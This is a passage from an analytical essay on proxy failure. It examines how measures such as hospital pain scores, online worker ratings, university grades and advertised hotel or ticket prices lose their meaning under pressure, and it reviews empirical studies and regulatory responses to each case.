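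The increase was about one extra case per 7,400 patient-days, and some patients might accept that risk for better pain relief. There was also no comparison group, and staff may have become better at reporting sedation. This is still the most direct evidence that acting on the score could cause harm, but it concerns drugs that nurses gave to inpatients under supervision, and most of the opioid crisis involved drugs that people took at home.

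### Did better survey scores require more opioids?

Many doctors believed that Medicare's survey rewarded them for prescribing opioids. Jay Lee, a surgical trainee at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues tested this using 31,481 patients who had surgery at 47 Michigan hospitals between 2012 and 2014. HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores* reports that they used a single insurer's claims to divide the hospitals into five groups by the average quantity of opioids that patients obtained in the 30 days after discharge. They then compared the groups by the percentage of patients who said that staff had "always" controlled their pain well, and by how that percentage compared with national benchmarks. According to ECRI (2017), neither measure was associated with prescribing, with or without adjustment for other illnesses, the mix of operations and long-term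 opioid use before surgery.

A larger study by Jena, Goldman and Karaca-Mandic (2016) found a weak link between hospitals' scores on the survey's pain measure and new opioid use. It examined 623,957 hospital stays by Medicare patients at 2,512 hospitals. About 15% of stays led to a new opioid prescription within a week of discharge. New opioid use was 0.89 percentage points higher, or 6% in relative terms, at hospitals at the 75th percentile on the pain measure than at those at the 25th. Lee's study, with only 47 hospitals, could easily have missed a difference that small. The link could also exist only because opioids relieve pain, and not because doctors were trying to improve their ratings.

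The survey asked about pain during the hospital stay, but both studies counted prescriptions filled afterwards. Neither compared prescribing before and after Medicare tied payments to the answers, which would have been a better test of closed failure. The studies do show that a hospital could not expect to gain much on the survey by sending patients home with more pills. Doctors might still have prescribed more because they mistakenly thought it would raise scores, and such a belief can change behaviour as much as a correct one.

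Later evidence suggests that such a belief would have been mistaken. OR Manager reports that 43 Michigan hospitals cut their average prescription from 26 pills to 18 within a year of adopting prescribing guidelines for nine common operations, and patients' ratings of pain and satisfaction did not change. Patients took only about half of what they received, even as prescriptions shrank. *Impact of opioid-free analgesia on pain severity and patient satisfaction after discharge* compared surgical patients in 25 countries who went home with opioids with those who did not. The opioid group spent a median of 20% of the following week in severe pain and the other group 10%, perhaps because doctors gave opioids to the patients they expected to have the most pain. Yet both groups gave their pain treatment a median rating of 90 out of 100, so satisfaction seems to be a rather insensitive measure of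 pain.

The financial stakes were also small. By 2017, Medicare was withholding 2% of hospitals' basic payments and redistributing the money according to performance. Patients' experience determined a quarter of a hospital's performance score, and pain made up about a tenth of that quarter. For a hospital with $100 million in such payments, roughly $50,000 of the withheld money depended on pain. Publicity and pressure from managers may have mattered more. The payments cannot have caused the long rise in American opioid prescribing, because prescribing peaked in 2012, the year Medicare first linked payment to the survey.

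### Marketing and triplicate forms

OxyContin prescriptions grew from about 317,000 in 1996 to 7.2 million in 2001, and annual sales had passed $1 billion by 2000. Much of this growth came before the Joint Commission's standards took effect. But the American Pain Society's campaign and OxyContin's launch both date from 1996, so timing alone cannot separate their effects.

Alpert and colleagues used differences between states instead. When Purdue launched OxyContin, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas had triplicate prescription programmes. To prescribe OxyContin or another tightly controlled drug, a doctor had to use a special state form, keep one copy and give the patient two more for the pharmacy, which sent one to a state monitoring agency. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. In Purdue's focus groups, doctors from these states showed little interest in OxyContin,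 and the company's researchers recommended promoting it only in other states.

By 2000, the other states were receiving more than two and a half times as much OxyContin per person as the triplicate states. Before 1996, overdose death rates had followed similar trends in the two groups but had been higher in the triplicate states. The other states then overtook them. By 2002, the rate had risen by 2.2 more deaths per 100,000 people in the other states than in the triplicate states, and by 2017 the difference was 11.3. Alpert and colleagues estimate that if the other states had had triplicate programmes in 1996, they would have had 34% fewer drug overdose deaths and 45% fewer opioid overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017. Many of the later deaths involved heroin and fentanyl, which some users turned to after Purdue made OxyContin harder to abuse in 2010.

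Indiana and Michigan provide a check on whether the forms themselves protected these states by creating a lasting culture of caution. Both had used triplicate forms but abandoned them in 1994, two years before the launch, and their overdose deaths then followed almost the same path as those in states that had never had the forms. All five triplicate states had dropped their programmes by 2004, yet their deaths continued to grow more slowly than those in other states. Purdue concentrated on doctors who already prescribed heavily, so a state that received little marketing at first would have continued to receive little. Alpert and colleagues have no state-by-state figures for the original campaign, but federal records for 2013–2016 show that Purdue still spent 44–71% more per person on payments to doctors in other states than in the triplicate states.

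This is strong evidence that OxyContin and its marketing caused many deaths, but only indirect evidence about pain scores. The method compares states, so it cancels out nationwide changes such as the Joint Commission's standards. But hospitals in the triplicate states had to follow those standards too, and after 2004 the forms no longer restrained their doctors' prescribing. Deaths still grew much more slowly there, which suggests that pain scoring without heavy marketing was not enough to produce the crisis that occurred elsewhere.

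### Why the blame does not divide neatly

Pain scoring could still have made the marketing more effective. A doctor who has just recorded a pain score of 7 may be more willing to listen to a sales representative offering a supposedly safe drug for severe pain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the campaign alone would cause 1 additional death per 100,000 people, the marketing alone would cause 2, and the two together cause 6. Removing the marketing would then prevent 5 of the 6 deaths (83%), and removing the campaign would prevent 4 (67%). These shares add up to 150% because removing either one would prevent the 3 deaths that require both.

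The same problem affects larger estimates. Alpert and colleagues estimate, by rough extrapolation, that the introduction of OxyContin explains 79% of the rise in the American overdose death rate since 1996. Pain scoring could still have contributed to more than the remaining 21%, because some of the 79% may have depended on doctors whom the campaign had made readier to prescribe. Measuring the score's contribution would require comparing hospitals that adopted it at different times but faced the same marketing. The Joint Commission introduced its standards nationally, so few such comparisons are possible.

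### Removing the questions

*No correlation between HCAHPS pain scores, opioid prescribing rates, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Medicare proposed in 2016 to stop counting the pain questions towards hospital payments from 2018. Medicare went ahead, although officials had found no good evidence that the questions affected prescribing. It also replaced them with questions about how often staff had talked to patients about their pain and how to treat it. The new questions lasted less than two years, and patients discharged from October 2019 onwards answered no questions about pain.

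The Joint Commission kept its standards but changed their emphasis. *Cancer pain assessment and management* describes requirements for January 2018 under which a numerical scale alone was "inadequate" for monitoring pain. Staff also had to consider how pain affected what a patient could do. For example, a patient who still rates their pain at 5 but can now walk and sleep may be doing well.

By then, many patients were complaining of the opposite problem. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had issued cautious guidelines on opioids in 2016, and some doctors and insurers applied them as rigid limits, even to people who had taken the drugs for years. In 2019, the guidelines' writers warned against this, and the FDA warned doctors not to stop opioids suddenly. A study of 113,618 long-term users, published in 2021, found 9.3 episodes of overdose or withdrawal per 100 person-years after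 doctors began reducing doses, compared with 5.5 among patients whose doses stayed the same. The reductions may not have caused the whole difference, because doctors may have cut doses for the patients who already worried them most.

Nothing ties this harm specifically to the deleted survey questions. State laws, insurers' limits and fear of prosecution were also discouraging prescriptions at the time. Surgical patients often had pills to spare, so a limit may do them little harm, but the same limit could be dangerous for a long-term user whose body has adapted to a high dose.

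Poku applied Campbell's law to health care in a 2016 essay, and O'Mahony (2017) warned of a related mistake, the "McNamara fallacy" of treating whatever cannot be measured as unimportant. The fallacy is named after the American defence secretary during the Vietnam War, and O'Mahony's examples are hospital death rates and British health service targets. The pain campaigners had a similar complaint about hospitals, which charted blood pressure every few hours but not pain. They responded by giving pain a number, which made it visible but encouraged staff to overlook what the number left out, such as alertness or the ability to walk. Removing the number from a payment formula does not solve the original problem of hospitals neglecting pain. *Inpatient pain assessment and decision-making in internal medicine and general surgery residents* reports that trainee doctors still struggled with the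 idea of pain as a vital sign, and that many looked to the patient's other vital signs to confirm that the pain was real.

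## Online ratings and university grades

A former patient could criticise a hospital in Medicare's survey without hurting anyone in particular. But a client who rates a freelancer, or a professor who grades a student, knows that person may lose work because of a low mark. Clients and professors therefore have reasons to inflate the marks they give, even if the freelancers and students never try to cheat.

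On a hiring website, future clients' goal is to find good workers. They use star ratings from past clients as a proxy for the quality of the work, and they reward high scores by hiring. Employers and graduate schools use university grades in much the same way. Clients, employers and graduate schools all depend on scores assigned by other people, who lose little when the scores stop being informative.

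### Rising scores on a hiring website

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large website where employers hire people for remote jobs such as programming, graphic design and data entry. When a contract ends, each side rates the other from 1 to 5 stars on six aspects, including skills and communication. The website reveals both ratings at once, so neither side can answer a bad rating with another. Between early 2007 and May 2016, workers' average score rose from 3.74 to 4.85, and the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Average scores also rose in the four other marketplaces for which the researchers obtained data, including a home-sharing site.

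Scores rose in much the same way for new and experienced workers, for cheap and expensive jobs, and for employers hiring for the first time, so the rise probably wasn't only the result of the website attracting more skilled people or matching them better to jobs. Filippas and colleagues used the comments that employers wrote alongside their scores to estimate how much of the rise reflected greater satisfaction. They trained a program on early reviews to predict the score from the comment, then applied it to later reviews. The average score rose from 3.96 at the start of this comparison to 4.86 in early 2016, but the program predicted an average of only 4.25 from the later comments.

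About two-thirds of the rise therefore came from employers giving more stars for the same comments. The estimate depends on the method. A program trained on reviews from later years gave 57%, and *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, estimated at least 35–45%. All of these may be too low, because written praise can inflate too. The average rating from employers who called the work "terrible" also rose, from 1.4 stars in 2008 to 2.4 in 2015.

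The website also began asking employers for a private opinion, which it promised not to show to workers or other employers. About 15% said they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, yet fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who would definitely not hire the worker again, 28% publicly gave four stars or more. Over nine months, the average private score fell while the average public score for the same contracts rose slightly.

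In March 2015, the website started showing workers' average private scores on their profiles. It updated each average only after five new ratings, so that workers could not tell who had given which score. Private scores began to rise immediately, but the comments hardly became more favourable. The gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the comments widened by about 0.13 points on the ten-point scale.

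This change is small, but it is unusually direct evidence of closed failure, because employers were answering the same question as before and the main difference was that their answers now affected workers' chances of being hired. Fear of retaliation is an unlikely motive, since workers usually could not identify their critics. Filippas and colleagues think that employers did not want to harm anyone's prospects, though they allow that workers may also have started telling employers how much the private scores mattered.

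### Why low scores become harder to give

Filippas and colleagues suggest that inflation can reinforce itself. As high scores become normal, a low score does more damage, so employers become more reluctant to give one. As an invented example, suppose that 100 good workers and 100 poor ones each do one job. The good workers do 80 satisfactory jobs and 20 mediocre ones, while the poor workers do 60 satisfactory, 20 mediocre and 20 disastrous ones. Employers always give satisfactory work a high score and disastrous work a low one, but they may be lenient about mediocre work.

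| Mediocre jobs that get a low score | Low scores for good workers | Low scores for poor workers | Chance that a low scorer is good | Chance that a high scorer is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 40 | 33% | 57% |
| Half | 10 | 30 | 25% | 56% |
| One in ten | 2 | 22 | 8% | 56% |
| None | 0 | 20 | 0% | 56% |

When every employer is strict, a third of the workers with low scores are good, but if only one mediocre job in ten gets a low score, a worker with a low score looks almost certain to be poor. An employer who stays strict therefore does more harm to a good worker who had an off day. Choosing a worker with a high score is then barely better than choosing at random, which would get the client a good worker half the time.

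This illustration follows a variant that Filippas and colleagues put in an appendix. Their main model gives a different result. In that model a job goes either well or badly, and an employer never gives a low score for a good job. After a bad job, the employer weighs a benefit from honesty, b, against a fraction c of the pay the worker would lose. The employer gives a false high score if b is less than cΔw, where Δw is the worker's loss. If p is the share of employers who report honestly, then

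Δw = θ(1 − θ)(q_H − q_L)² / (k − pk²)

Here θ is the share of good workers, q_H and q_L are the chances that good and poor workers do a job well, and k is the overall chance of a bad job. Suppose half the workers are good, good workers succeed 80% of the time and poor workers 20%, and a successful job is worth 1. The loss from a low score is then 0.36 when every employer is honest, and it falls towards 0.18 as the share of honest employers approaches zero. Leniency makes a high score less valuable without changing what a low score implies about a worker, so employers have less reason to lie as more of them do, and inflation levels off.

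Low scores become more damaging only if employers keep reporting the worst jobs honestly after becoming lenient about mediocre ones. Employers' private answers suggest that many do. Among those who said privately that they would definitely not rehire a worker, the most common public score was one star, although more than a quarter gave four or more. Both versions of the model predict less inflation where raters have little reason to spare anyone, and Filippas and colleagues note that reviews of films and products are more spread out.

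### Princeton and Harvard

University teachers grade generously partly out of kindness, but also because they compete for students. *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025), by Harvard's dean of undergraduate education, describes the pressures there. Large enrolments bring teaching work for a professor's graduate students and may help a department win new posts. Teachers also worry that strict grading will lower the ratings students give them. Grades are in fact weak predictors of those ratings, but a mistaken belief can still change behaviour, as with doctors and Medicare's survey. About half of the teachers in Claybaugh's survey said they could not award the grades students had earned. The share of Harvard College grades that were A's rose from 24% in 2005 to 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025.

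The evidence that standards fell is weaker here than for the hiring website, because Harvard has no second measure of students' work over the same period. Students reported 6.3 hours of work outside class per course in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015, so some of them may have earned their higher grades. But nearly all the teachers surveyed thought grades no longer matched the quality of the work. Grades also rose very fast in some subjects. *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (Rinard, 2026) reports that the share of A's in Harvard's philosophy courses went from 30% in 2015–16 to 66% a decade later. It is hard to believe that students improved that much at philosophy in ten years.

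Princeton had tried to reverse the trend in 2004, when it asked departments to limit grades in the A range (A-plus, A and A-minus) to 35% of those in undergraduate courses. The share fell from nearly half to about 40%, but other leading universities did not adopt similar limits. Princeton dropped the policy a decade later after critics complained that it disadvantaged students applying for jobs and graduate school, according to Reason's *60% of Harvard Grades Were A's in 2025* (2026). By 2024–25, the A range made up 66.7% of grades.

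The complaint describes a first-mover disadvantage, but it does not prove that Princeton's graduates lost jobs. The policy could become hard to defend as soon as students and their parents believed that graduates might lose them.

At Harvard, a strict teacher could lose students to a lenient colleague, so a university subcommittee concluded that urging everyone to grade more strictly would not work. Alisha Holland, a subcommittee member, told a faculty meeting that a cap on A's "binds us all equally", according to Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)*. In May 2026, the faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A's in each course to 20% of the students plus four, starting in autumn 2027. They also voted 364 to 292 against letting courses opt out, according to CBS News' *Harvard faculty votes to limit number of A's awarded*.

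The four extra A's help small classes, which often attract advanced students. A teacher can award six A's in a seminar of 10 (60%) and 24 in a course of 100 (24%). The subcommittee expected A's to fall to about 35% of grades overall, roughly their share in 2011. Teachers can still award as many A-minuses as they like.

Harvard is now acting as a central optimiser for its own grades, but it has no more power over other universities than Princeton had. Harvard College's *A Proposal for Updating Grading Policies* summary (2026) answers the objection that such policies have failed before by pointing to the unlimited A-minuses and the uniform application of the cap. The unlimited A-minuses should make a real difference. If A's fall from 60% to 35% of grades and every lost A becomes an A-minus, which counts as 3.67 on a four-point scale, the average falls by only about 0.08, much less than it could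 under a cap on the whole A range. Harvard also plans to explain the policy on transcripts, which may help students with an admissions officer who reads them carefully, but not with a computer filter that rejects everyone below a certain average.

### Shifted and compressed scales

Uniform inflation preserves the differences between grades until it pushes them against the top of the scale, where it compresses them. Suppose four students deserve averages of 2.7, 3.0, 3.3 and 3.7. Adding 0.3 to each preserves their order and the gaps between them, and an employer who knows about the increase can subtract it. But if the increase is 1.3 and the scale stops at 4.0, all four students get a 4.0, and their averages no longer distinguish them even if the employer knows the size of the increase.

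A shift can also mislead people if it happens at different times or in different places. A score of 4.5 on the hiring website was well above average in 2007 and well below it in 2016, so old and new ratings are not comparable. Students can likewise gain an advantage by choosing courses where grades have risen most. Claybaugh reports that students avoid courses they would find more interesting for fear of an A-minus.

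Compression can make the remaining differences between scores meaningless. A harsh marker or a bad day can lower any grade, and this noise matters more when little else separates the candidates. In 2025, Harvard students needed an average of 3.989 to qualify for *summa cum laude*, its highest honours. A student taking 32 courses, with an A-minus worth 3.67, could still qualify with one A-minus but not two. Harvard College's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026) says that eligibility had come to depend on averages calculated to five decimal places, and that graduate admissions officers and employers were relying on informal contacts instead of transcripts, which favours students who know the right people.

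Filippas and colleagues tried to measure the loss of information on the hiring website. For each quarter, they calculated how much of the variation in scores was explained by which worker received them. The unexplained share grew from 32% in 2007 to 70% in 2016. Their calculation assumes that workers' abilities remained equally varied. If many of the weakest workers left the website, the unexplained share would have grown even without score inflation.

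A compressed scale can still be useful for some decisions. If 60% of students receive an A, the grade separates them from the other 40%, which may be enough for an employer who only wants to avoid weak candidates. A prize committee can't use it to identify the best student in the year. Harvard's cap raises the dividing line, which makes an A more informative about the strongest students but could leave about half of all grades at A-minus.

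### Making scores informative again

Online marketplaces have mostly tried to make it safer for raters to be honest. After Airbnb began revealing hosts' and guests' reviews simultaneously, the share of five-star ratings fell by only 1.2%, according to research that Filippas and colleagues cite. eBay had more success when it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, since feedback about sellers became more informative and buyers became more satisfied. These measures reduce raters' fear of retaliation but do little about their sympathy for the person they are rating. Private feedback deals with both, as long as it has no consequences for workers. It begins to inflate as well once future employers can see it.

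Another approach is to change what the scores mean. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) describes a randomised trial on the same hiring website, in which some employers chose among specific descriptions of a worker's performance instead of numbers. The descriptions produced less inflated and more informative ratings. However, they were part of an additional question, and the paper warns that changes that work at first may have little effect in the long term, because raters' habits change.

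Universities can also publish course averages, so that readers of a transcript know how impressive an A is. Cornell began posting the median grade of each course online in 1998, but for years it left the medians off transcripts, so employers reading a transcript could not see which A's were easy. Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman found in a 2009 study that students used the medians to choose leniently graded courses, which pushed grades up further. A recent Yale report recommends showing on the transcript where a student stands in each class, so that people who use grades to select candidates would see it.

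Ranks have the advantage that they cannot inflate. Harvard's faculty voted 498 to 157 to use average percentile rank, instead of the grade average, for internal honours and prizes, as Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* reports. For each course, Harvard will order the n students from lowest to highest, and the one in position r will get a percentile rank of

(r − 1) / (n − 1)

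Students with the same grade all receive the average of their percentile ranks. In a class of 100 where 60 students get A's, each A counts as 70%. If only 24 get A's, each counts as 88%. The class average is always 50%, however generously the teacher grades. Teachers can submit raw scores to separate students with the same letter grade.

But a rank doesn't show how good the other students were. An excellent mathematician may come near the bottom of a class full of excellent mathematicians, so a student who cares about honours would do better to choose weaker classmates. The editorial board of the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, makes a similar objection to the cap in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), arguing that a common grading standard does not require a common distribution of grades. The subcommittee replied, in effect, that an A should indicate distinction as well as mastery,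 and that because distinction is relative, the requirement for an A should rise if all students improve.

Grade caps can reduce compression, but they can also drive students away from the courses they affect. In 2004, Wellesley College capped the average grade in most of its courses at a B-plus. Economics and the sciences already graded below that level, so the cap mainly affected the humanities and other social sciences. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014) found that the cap spread out grades at the top, but also reduced enrolments in the affected departments, lowered students' ratings of their professors and widened racial gaps in grades. Wellesley's lenient departments had apparently been attracting some students with their grades, as Harvard's teachers suspected their colleagues of doing.

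Harvard's cap is not yet compulsory, but Claybaugh has urged teachers to follow it from autumn 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026) reports that some arts and performance courses are replacing impressionistic grading with more concrete measures, while others are considering dropping letter grades. Concrete measures may make it easier to justify giving one musician an A and another an A-minus. But they also give students a new target, and the features of a performance that are easy to count may not be the ones that make it good.

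## Markets: advertised prices and hidden fees

A traveller comparing hotels wants the best room for the money, counting every charge on the final bill. Search results often show only an advertised price, so hotels compete on that. Travellers are the evaluators, and the advertised price is their proxy for the full cost. A hotel can lower its advertised price by cutting its own costs or by moving part of its charge into a fee that appears later.

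Many economists would expect competition to correct this, because an honest rival could expose the fee and win the customers. Carl Shapiro made a similar argument in 1995 about equipment that needs expensive supplies or repairs. He argued that a manufacturer could charge more for the machine and less for the supplies, tell buyers that their total bill would be lower, and profit from their business.

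### Why an honest rival wins nobody

In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) explain why this may not happen. In an adapted version of their example, a room costs a hotel $100 to supply. Half the guests overlook a $20 charge for extras such as parking or telephone calls, which cost the hotel nothing to provide. The other half know about the charge and go to some trouble, equivalent to losing $5, to avoid it. The charge brings in an average of $10 per guest, so competition pushes the advertised price down to $90.

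A rival now advertises rooms at $100 with no fees and warns travellers about the other hotels.

| | Hotel advertising $90 | Rival advertising $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Price an unaware guest compares | $90 | $100 |
| What an unaware guest ends up paying | $110 | $100 |
| What an informed guest pays, counting inconvenience | $95 | $100 |

Guests who miss the warning choose the $90 room, and so do those who hear it, because they learn to avoid the fee. The rival has reduced its competitors' income from fees without gaining a customer. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". The other hotels would like to turn informed guests away, but cannot distinguish them from guests who will pay the fee.

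Write α for the share of buyers who overlook the fee, p̄ for the highest fee a seller can get away with, and e for the effort of avoiding it. In a fully competitive market, fees lower the advertised price by αp̄. Hidden fees survive if this discount is worth more to an informed buyer than the effort of avoiding the fee:

α > e / p̄

In the example, the threshold is 5/20, or 25%. If avoiding the fee took $12 of effort, the threshold would rise to 12/20, or 60%. An informed guest would then spend $102 in money and effort at the $90 hotel and prefer the rival. In the model, hotels would respond by openly advertising an $88 room and a $12 fee, and everyone would pay $100.

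Competition holds down profits in this model. Hotels pass the fee revenue on as a lower room price, so they earn no more than they would without the fee. Unaware guests therefore subsidise informed ones, who also waste effort avoiding services that cost nothing to supply. Gabaix and Laibson also show that when publicising a fee is expensive, hidden fees survive more easily in less competitive markets.

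The model depends on buyers who don't think about the fee at all. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although over a printer's life the ink can cost ten times as much as the printer itself. *Nested search* (2026) describes other models in which fully rational buyers face hidden fees because looking up prices takes time and effort. Gabaix and Laibson argue that sellers in such models would disclose their fees if they could do so for free, since rational buyers assume the worst about a missing price. Yet Hewlett-Packard's website put printing costs more clicks away than any other information about its printers.

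More recent evidence of inattention comes from a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint against Hopper, which sold itself as "the travel app with no hidden fees". Mondaq's *FTC Settles With Travel App Hopper For $35 Million Over Hidden Fees* summarises the complaint. According to the complaint, Hopper's own tests found that 15% of users paid an optional tip when the app showed it and left the box empty, 25% when the app selected the tip in advance, and 75% when it also hid the tip further down the page. Hopper settled in July 2026, so no court tested these figures. If they are right, most users overlooked a fee they could have avoided by scrolling down.

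The curse of debiasing disappears when a fee is unavoidable. If every guest has to pay the $20, competition pushes the advertised price down to $80 and everyone pays $100 in total. An informed guest then has no reason to prefer either hotel, but a guest who missed the warning still thinks the hotel that advertises its full price costs $20 more. Gabaix and Laibson find that sellers hide unavoidable fees as long as some buyers miss such warnings.

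### The StubHub experiment

StubHub, an American website for reselling event tickets, charged buyers an unavoidable fee of about 15% in 2015. Since January 2014, it had included the fee in its listed prices. In August 2015, it showed a random half of its US visitors prices without the fee until checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analysed the behaviour of several million users over ten days.

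Visitors who saw the fee late spent about 21% more than those who saw it from the start. They were 14% more likely to buy and spent 5% more per purchase because they chose better seats. A percentage fee makes upgrading look cheaper than it is. Moving from a $100 seat to a $150 seat adds $50 to the listed price but $57.50 to the bill.

Visitors in the late-fee group were 19% more likely to select a ticket, but 45% less likely to complete the purchase once they reached the final page, where the fee appeared. Fewer than a quarter went back to look for cheaper seats, and those who did had to work out the fee for each new ticket. The experiment did not measure whether buyers regretted their purchases. But the two groups differed only by chance and in how they saw prices, so the late-fee group apparently spent money it would have kept if the first price had included the fee.

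Experience with the site protected buyers only a little. Showing fees late raised spending by 22% among new visitors and by 15% among those who had visited at least ten times, though frequent visitors may differ in other ways. After StubHub began showing fees late across the whole site on 1 September, buyers who had already seen a late fee during the experiment spent as much per purchase as those seeing one for the first time. Showing fees late did not seem to drive buyers away, since people who bought that way were slightly more likely to return than those who bought with the fee shown upfront.

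An earlier experiment, in 2012, showed full prices from the start for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches and added fees late in the purchase for the rest. Visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for the matches with full prices shown from the start. That result could be due to chance, and some buyers may have switched to matches that looked cheaper, but it is consistent with the larger experiment.

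A German study by Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter reached a different result. They followed more than 34,000 customers of a cinema that hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people began a purchase, but more also abandoned it, and final sales did not change. The cinema's customers had probably already chosen a film, whereas StubHub's were comparing many seats at different prices. A hidden fee may do more damage when people are still using the price to choose.

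StubHub's switch is good evidence of closed failure. The company had included its fee in listed prices but stopped after learning how strongly buyers responded to prices without it. Ticketmaster and other ticket sites added their fees late, so StubHub had been losing sales by showing full prices when they did not. But the experiment compared two displays on one site, so it cannot show how many of those sales went to competitors.

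### One rule for every seller

Regulators can remove the disadvantage of honest pricing by requiring it of every seller. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025) covers live-event tickets and short-term lodging. Since 12 May 2025, businesses advertising prices for either have had to show the total, including mandatory fees, more prominently than other prices, though they can still charge the fees. Engadget's *FTC bans hidden junk fees on tickets and short-term lodging purchases* reports the agency's forecast that the rule would save people up to 53 million hours a year and more than $11 billion over a decade.

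Gabaix and Laibson had been doubtful about such rules. "Nobody yet knows how to compel transparency," they wrote, pointing out that a bank account has far too many possible charges to summarise in one number. A ticket or a hotel room is easier because the seller can add up the mandatory charges in advance.

In an early case, the FTC warned StubHub on 14 May 2025 that its listings still omitted mandatory fees, according to Ballard Spahr's *StubHub To Pay $10 Million For Failing To Disclose Full Price* (2026). StubHub later agreed to pay $10 million over listings from 12 to 14 May, without admitting or denying the allegations. A spokesperson told Fox Business that the settlement covered a limited number of transactions over those three days (*StubHub reaches settlement to refund $10 million to customers over 'deceptive' pricing*).

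Some hotel guests still find resort fees on their bills, as Elliott (2026) reports in *Resort fees have been "dead" for a year. Did anyone notice?* A hotel may list the fee separately if its advertised total included it, so these charges alone don't show that the rule has failed. A change in what people choose or pay would be better evidence of the rule's effect.

Since July 2024, a similar California law has required short-term lodging providers to include mandatory fees in advertised prices. Nordqvist (2026), in *Upfront rental prices changed competition as nightly rates rose in a study*, reports on a working paper by Jin, Wagman and Xing that compares Airbnb listings in San Francisco and San Diego with similar ones in Chicago and Seattle. After the change, guests in the California cities became more sensitive to price, and listings that relied heavily on cleaning fees were especially likely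 to leave the market. One would expect both effects if advertised prices had become a better guide to the full cost.

Average daily rates also rose by 4.8% relative to the comparison cities. The mix of properties changed too, so this does not mean that each host charged more. Jin and colleagues estimate that guests still gained on average, but the estimate relies on a model of how people choose, and the gain varied between neighbourhoods. With only four cities, local events could also account for some of the difference.

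The federal rule also lets sellers leave government charges, shipping and optional extras out of advertised totals. The total must therefore include StubHub's service fee, but not the parking and telephone charges in Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example. Sellers could turn mandatory fees into options that most customers will overlook, which would be another turn of the proxy treadmill. Hopper's tip was technically optional, and in that case the FTC relied mainly on its older, general power against unfair and deceptive practices. The agency originally proposed a rule for many more industries, including restaurants and food delivery, and in March 2026 it began considering one for rental housing, according to Mondaq's *Mitigating Litigation Risks From "Junk Fee" Class Actions* (2026).

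### Selection by profit

John and colleagues argue that competition limits proxy failure inside companies. Suppose a company pays its managers by the value of the orders they book, and they start accepting orders from customers who will never pay. The company itself loses money, so competitors with better measures take its place, even if nobody ever works out what went wrong. This takes time, and a company with little competition can survive for years. John and colleagues suggest that persistent proxy failure may be a sign that competitive pressure is weak.

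But selection by profit also favours practices that mislead customers, if they are profitable. In an example with invented numbers, an ordinary company earns 10 a year, one with a bad internal measure earns 8, and one that hides its fees earns 12. Companies grow in proportion to their profits. After ten years, relative to the ordinary company, the one with the bad measure has shrunk to about a tenth of its starting size and the one with hidden fees has grown to about six times its own. In practice, other companies would start hiding their fees long before then, and competition would gradually remove the extra profit, but the hidden fees would remain.

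Both Braganza and John et al. also argue that profit itself can diverge from welfare. A factory can raise its profits by polluting a river if the people downstream are not its customers. Companies can also spend money on persuading people to want a product instead of on improving it. Purdue marketed OxyContin this way with disastrous results, although the drug was a success when judged by sales alone.

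### Braganza's model

In Braganza's simulation, which also applies to science, agents compete in repeated rounds. Each agent has a talent, a level of effort and a practice, meaning how far its way of working aims at the proxy or at the goal. The agents first take turns choosing their effort, based on their competitors' scores and on how they weigh their wish to survive against their wish to do the job well. Then some of the low scorers go out of business, and copies of successful agents replace them, with small random changes in practice. The intensity of competition is the share of agents in danger of going out of business, so at 0.9 only the top tenth are safe.

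In this model, corruption means that practices shift towards the proxy and away from the goal. The main result for markets, as for science, is that corruption settles at a level set by how much of the goal the proxy captures and how much agents care about the goal. The intensity of competition affects the pressure towards that level. Competition also does some good by making agents work harder and selecting talented ones. Effort is highest when competition is moderate, because agents have little reason to try when competition is very mild and many have little hope of winning when it is very intense.

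Applied to markets, the result means that some industries can serve people well while others do harm under the same rules. A bakery run only for profit still has to make bread people like, whereas a cigarette company run the same way will sell more of a product that kills many of its customers. In Braganza's terms, profit captures much more of the goal for the bakery, and the cigarette company would need stronger scruples to behave equally well.

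The model shows that this pattern is possible, but Braganza did not measure how much companies care about welfare or how closely profit tracks it. He points out that reported wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, whereas material use rises in proportion to income. Doubling an income from $50,000 to $100,000 therefore adds about as much wellbeing as doubling it from $10,000 to $20,000, but five times as much material use. This is a good reason not to treat national income as a measure of welfare. It is weaker evidence of proxy failure, because markets select companies by profit rather than national income, and because extra income would probably matter less to richer people even if every company served its customers perfectly.

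### Repeat custom, reputation and taxes

The standard economic reply is that markets and governments have ways to correct the drift. One is repeat purchase, which the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler analysed in 1981. A seller who cheats a customer gains once but loses that customer's future business. Suppose a hotel can gain $20 from a surprise fee, earns $5 from each honest stay, and never again sees a guest it has cheated. If an honestly treated guest returns after each stay with probability r, the hotel can expect r/(1 − r) further stays. Honesty pays if

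5r / (1 − r) > 20

which requires r to be above 80%. A neighbourhood café may meet that condition, but a hotel in a city that most guests visit once will not.

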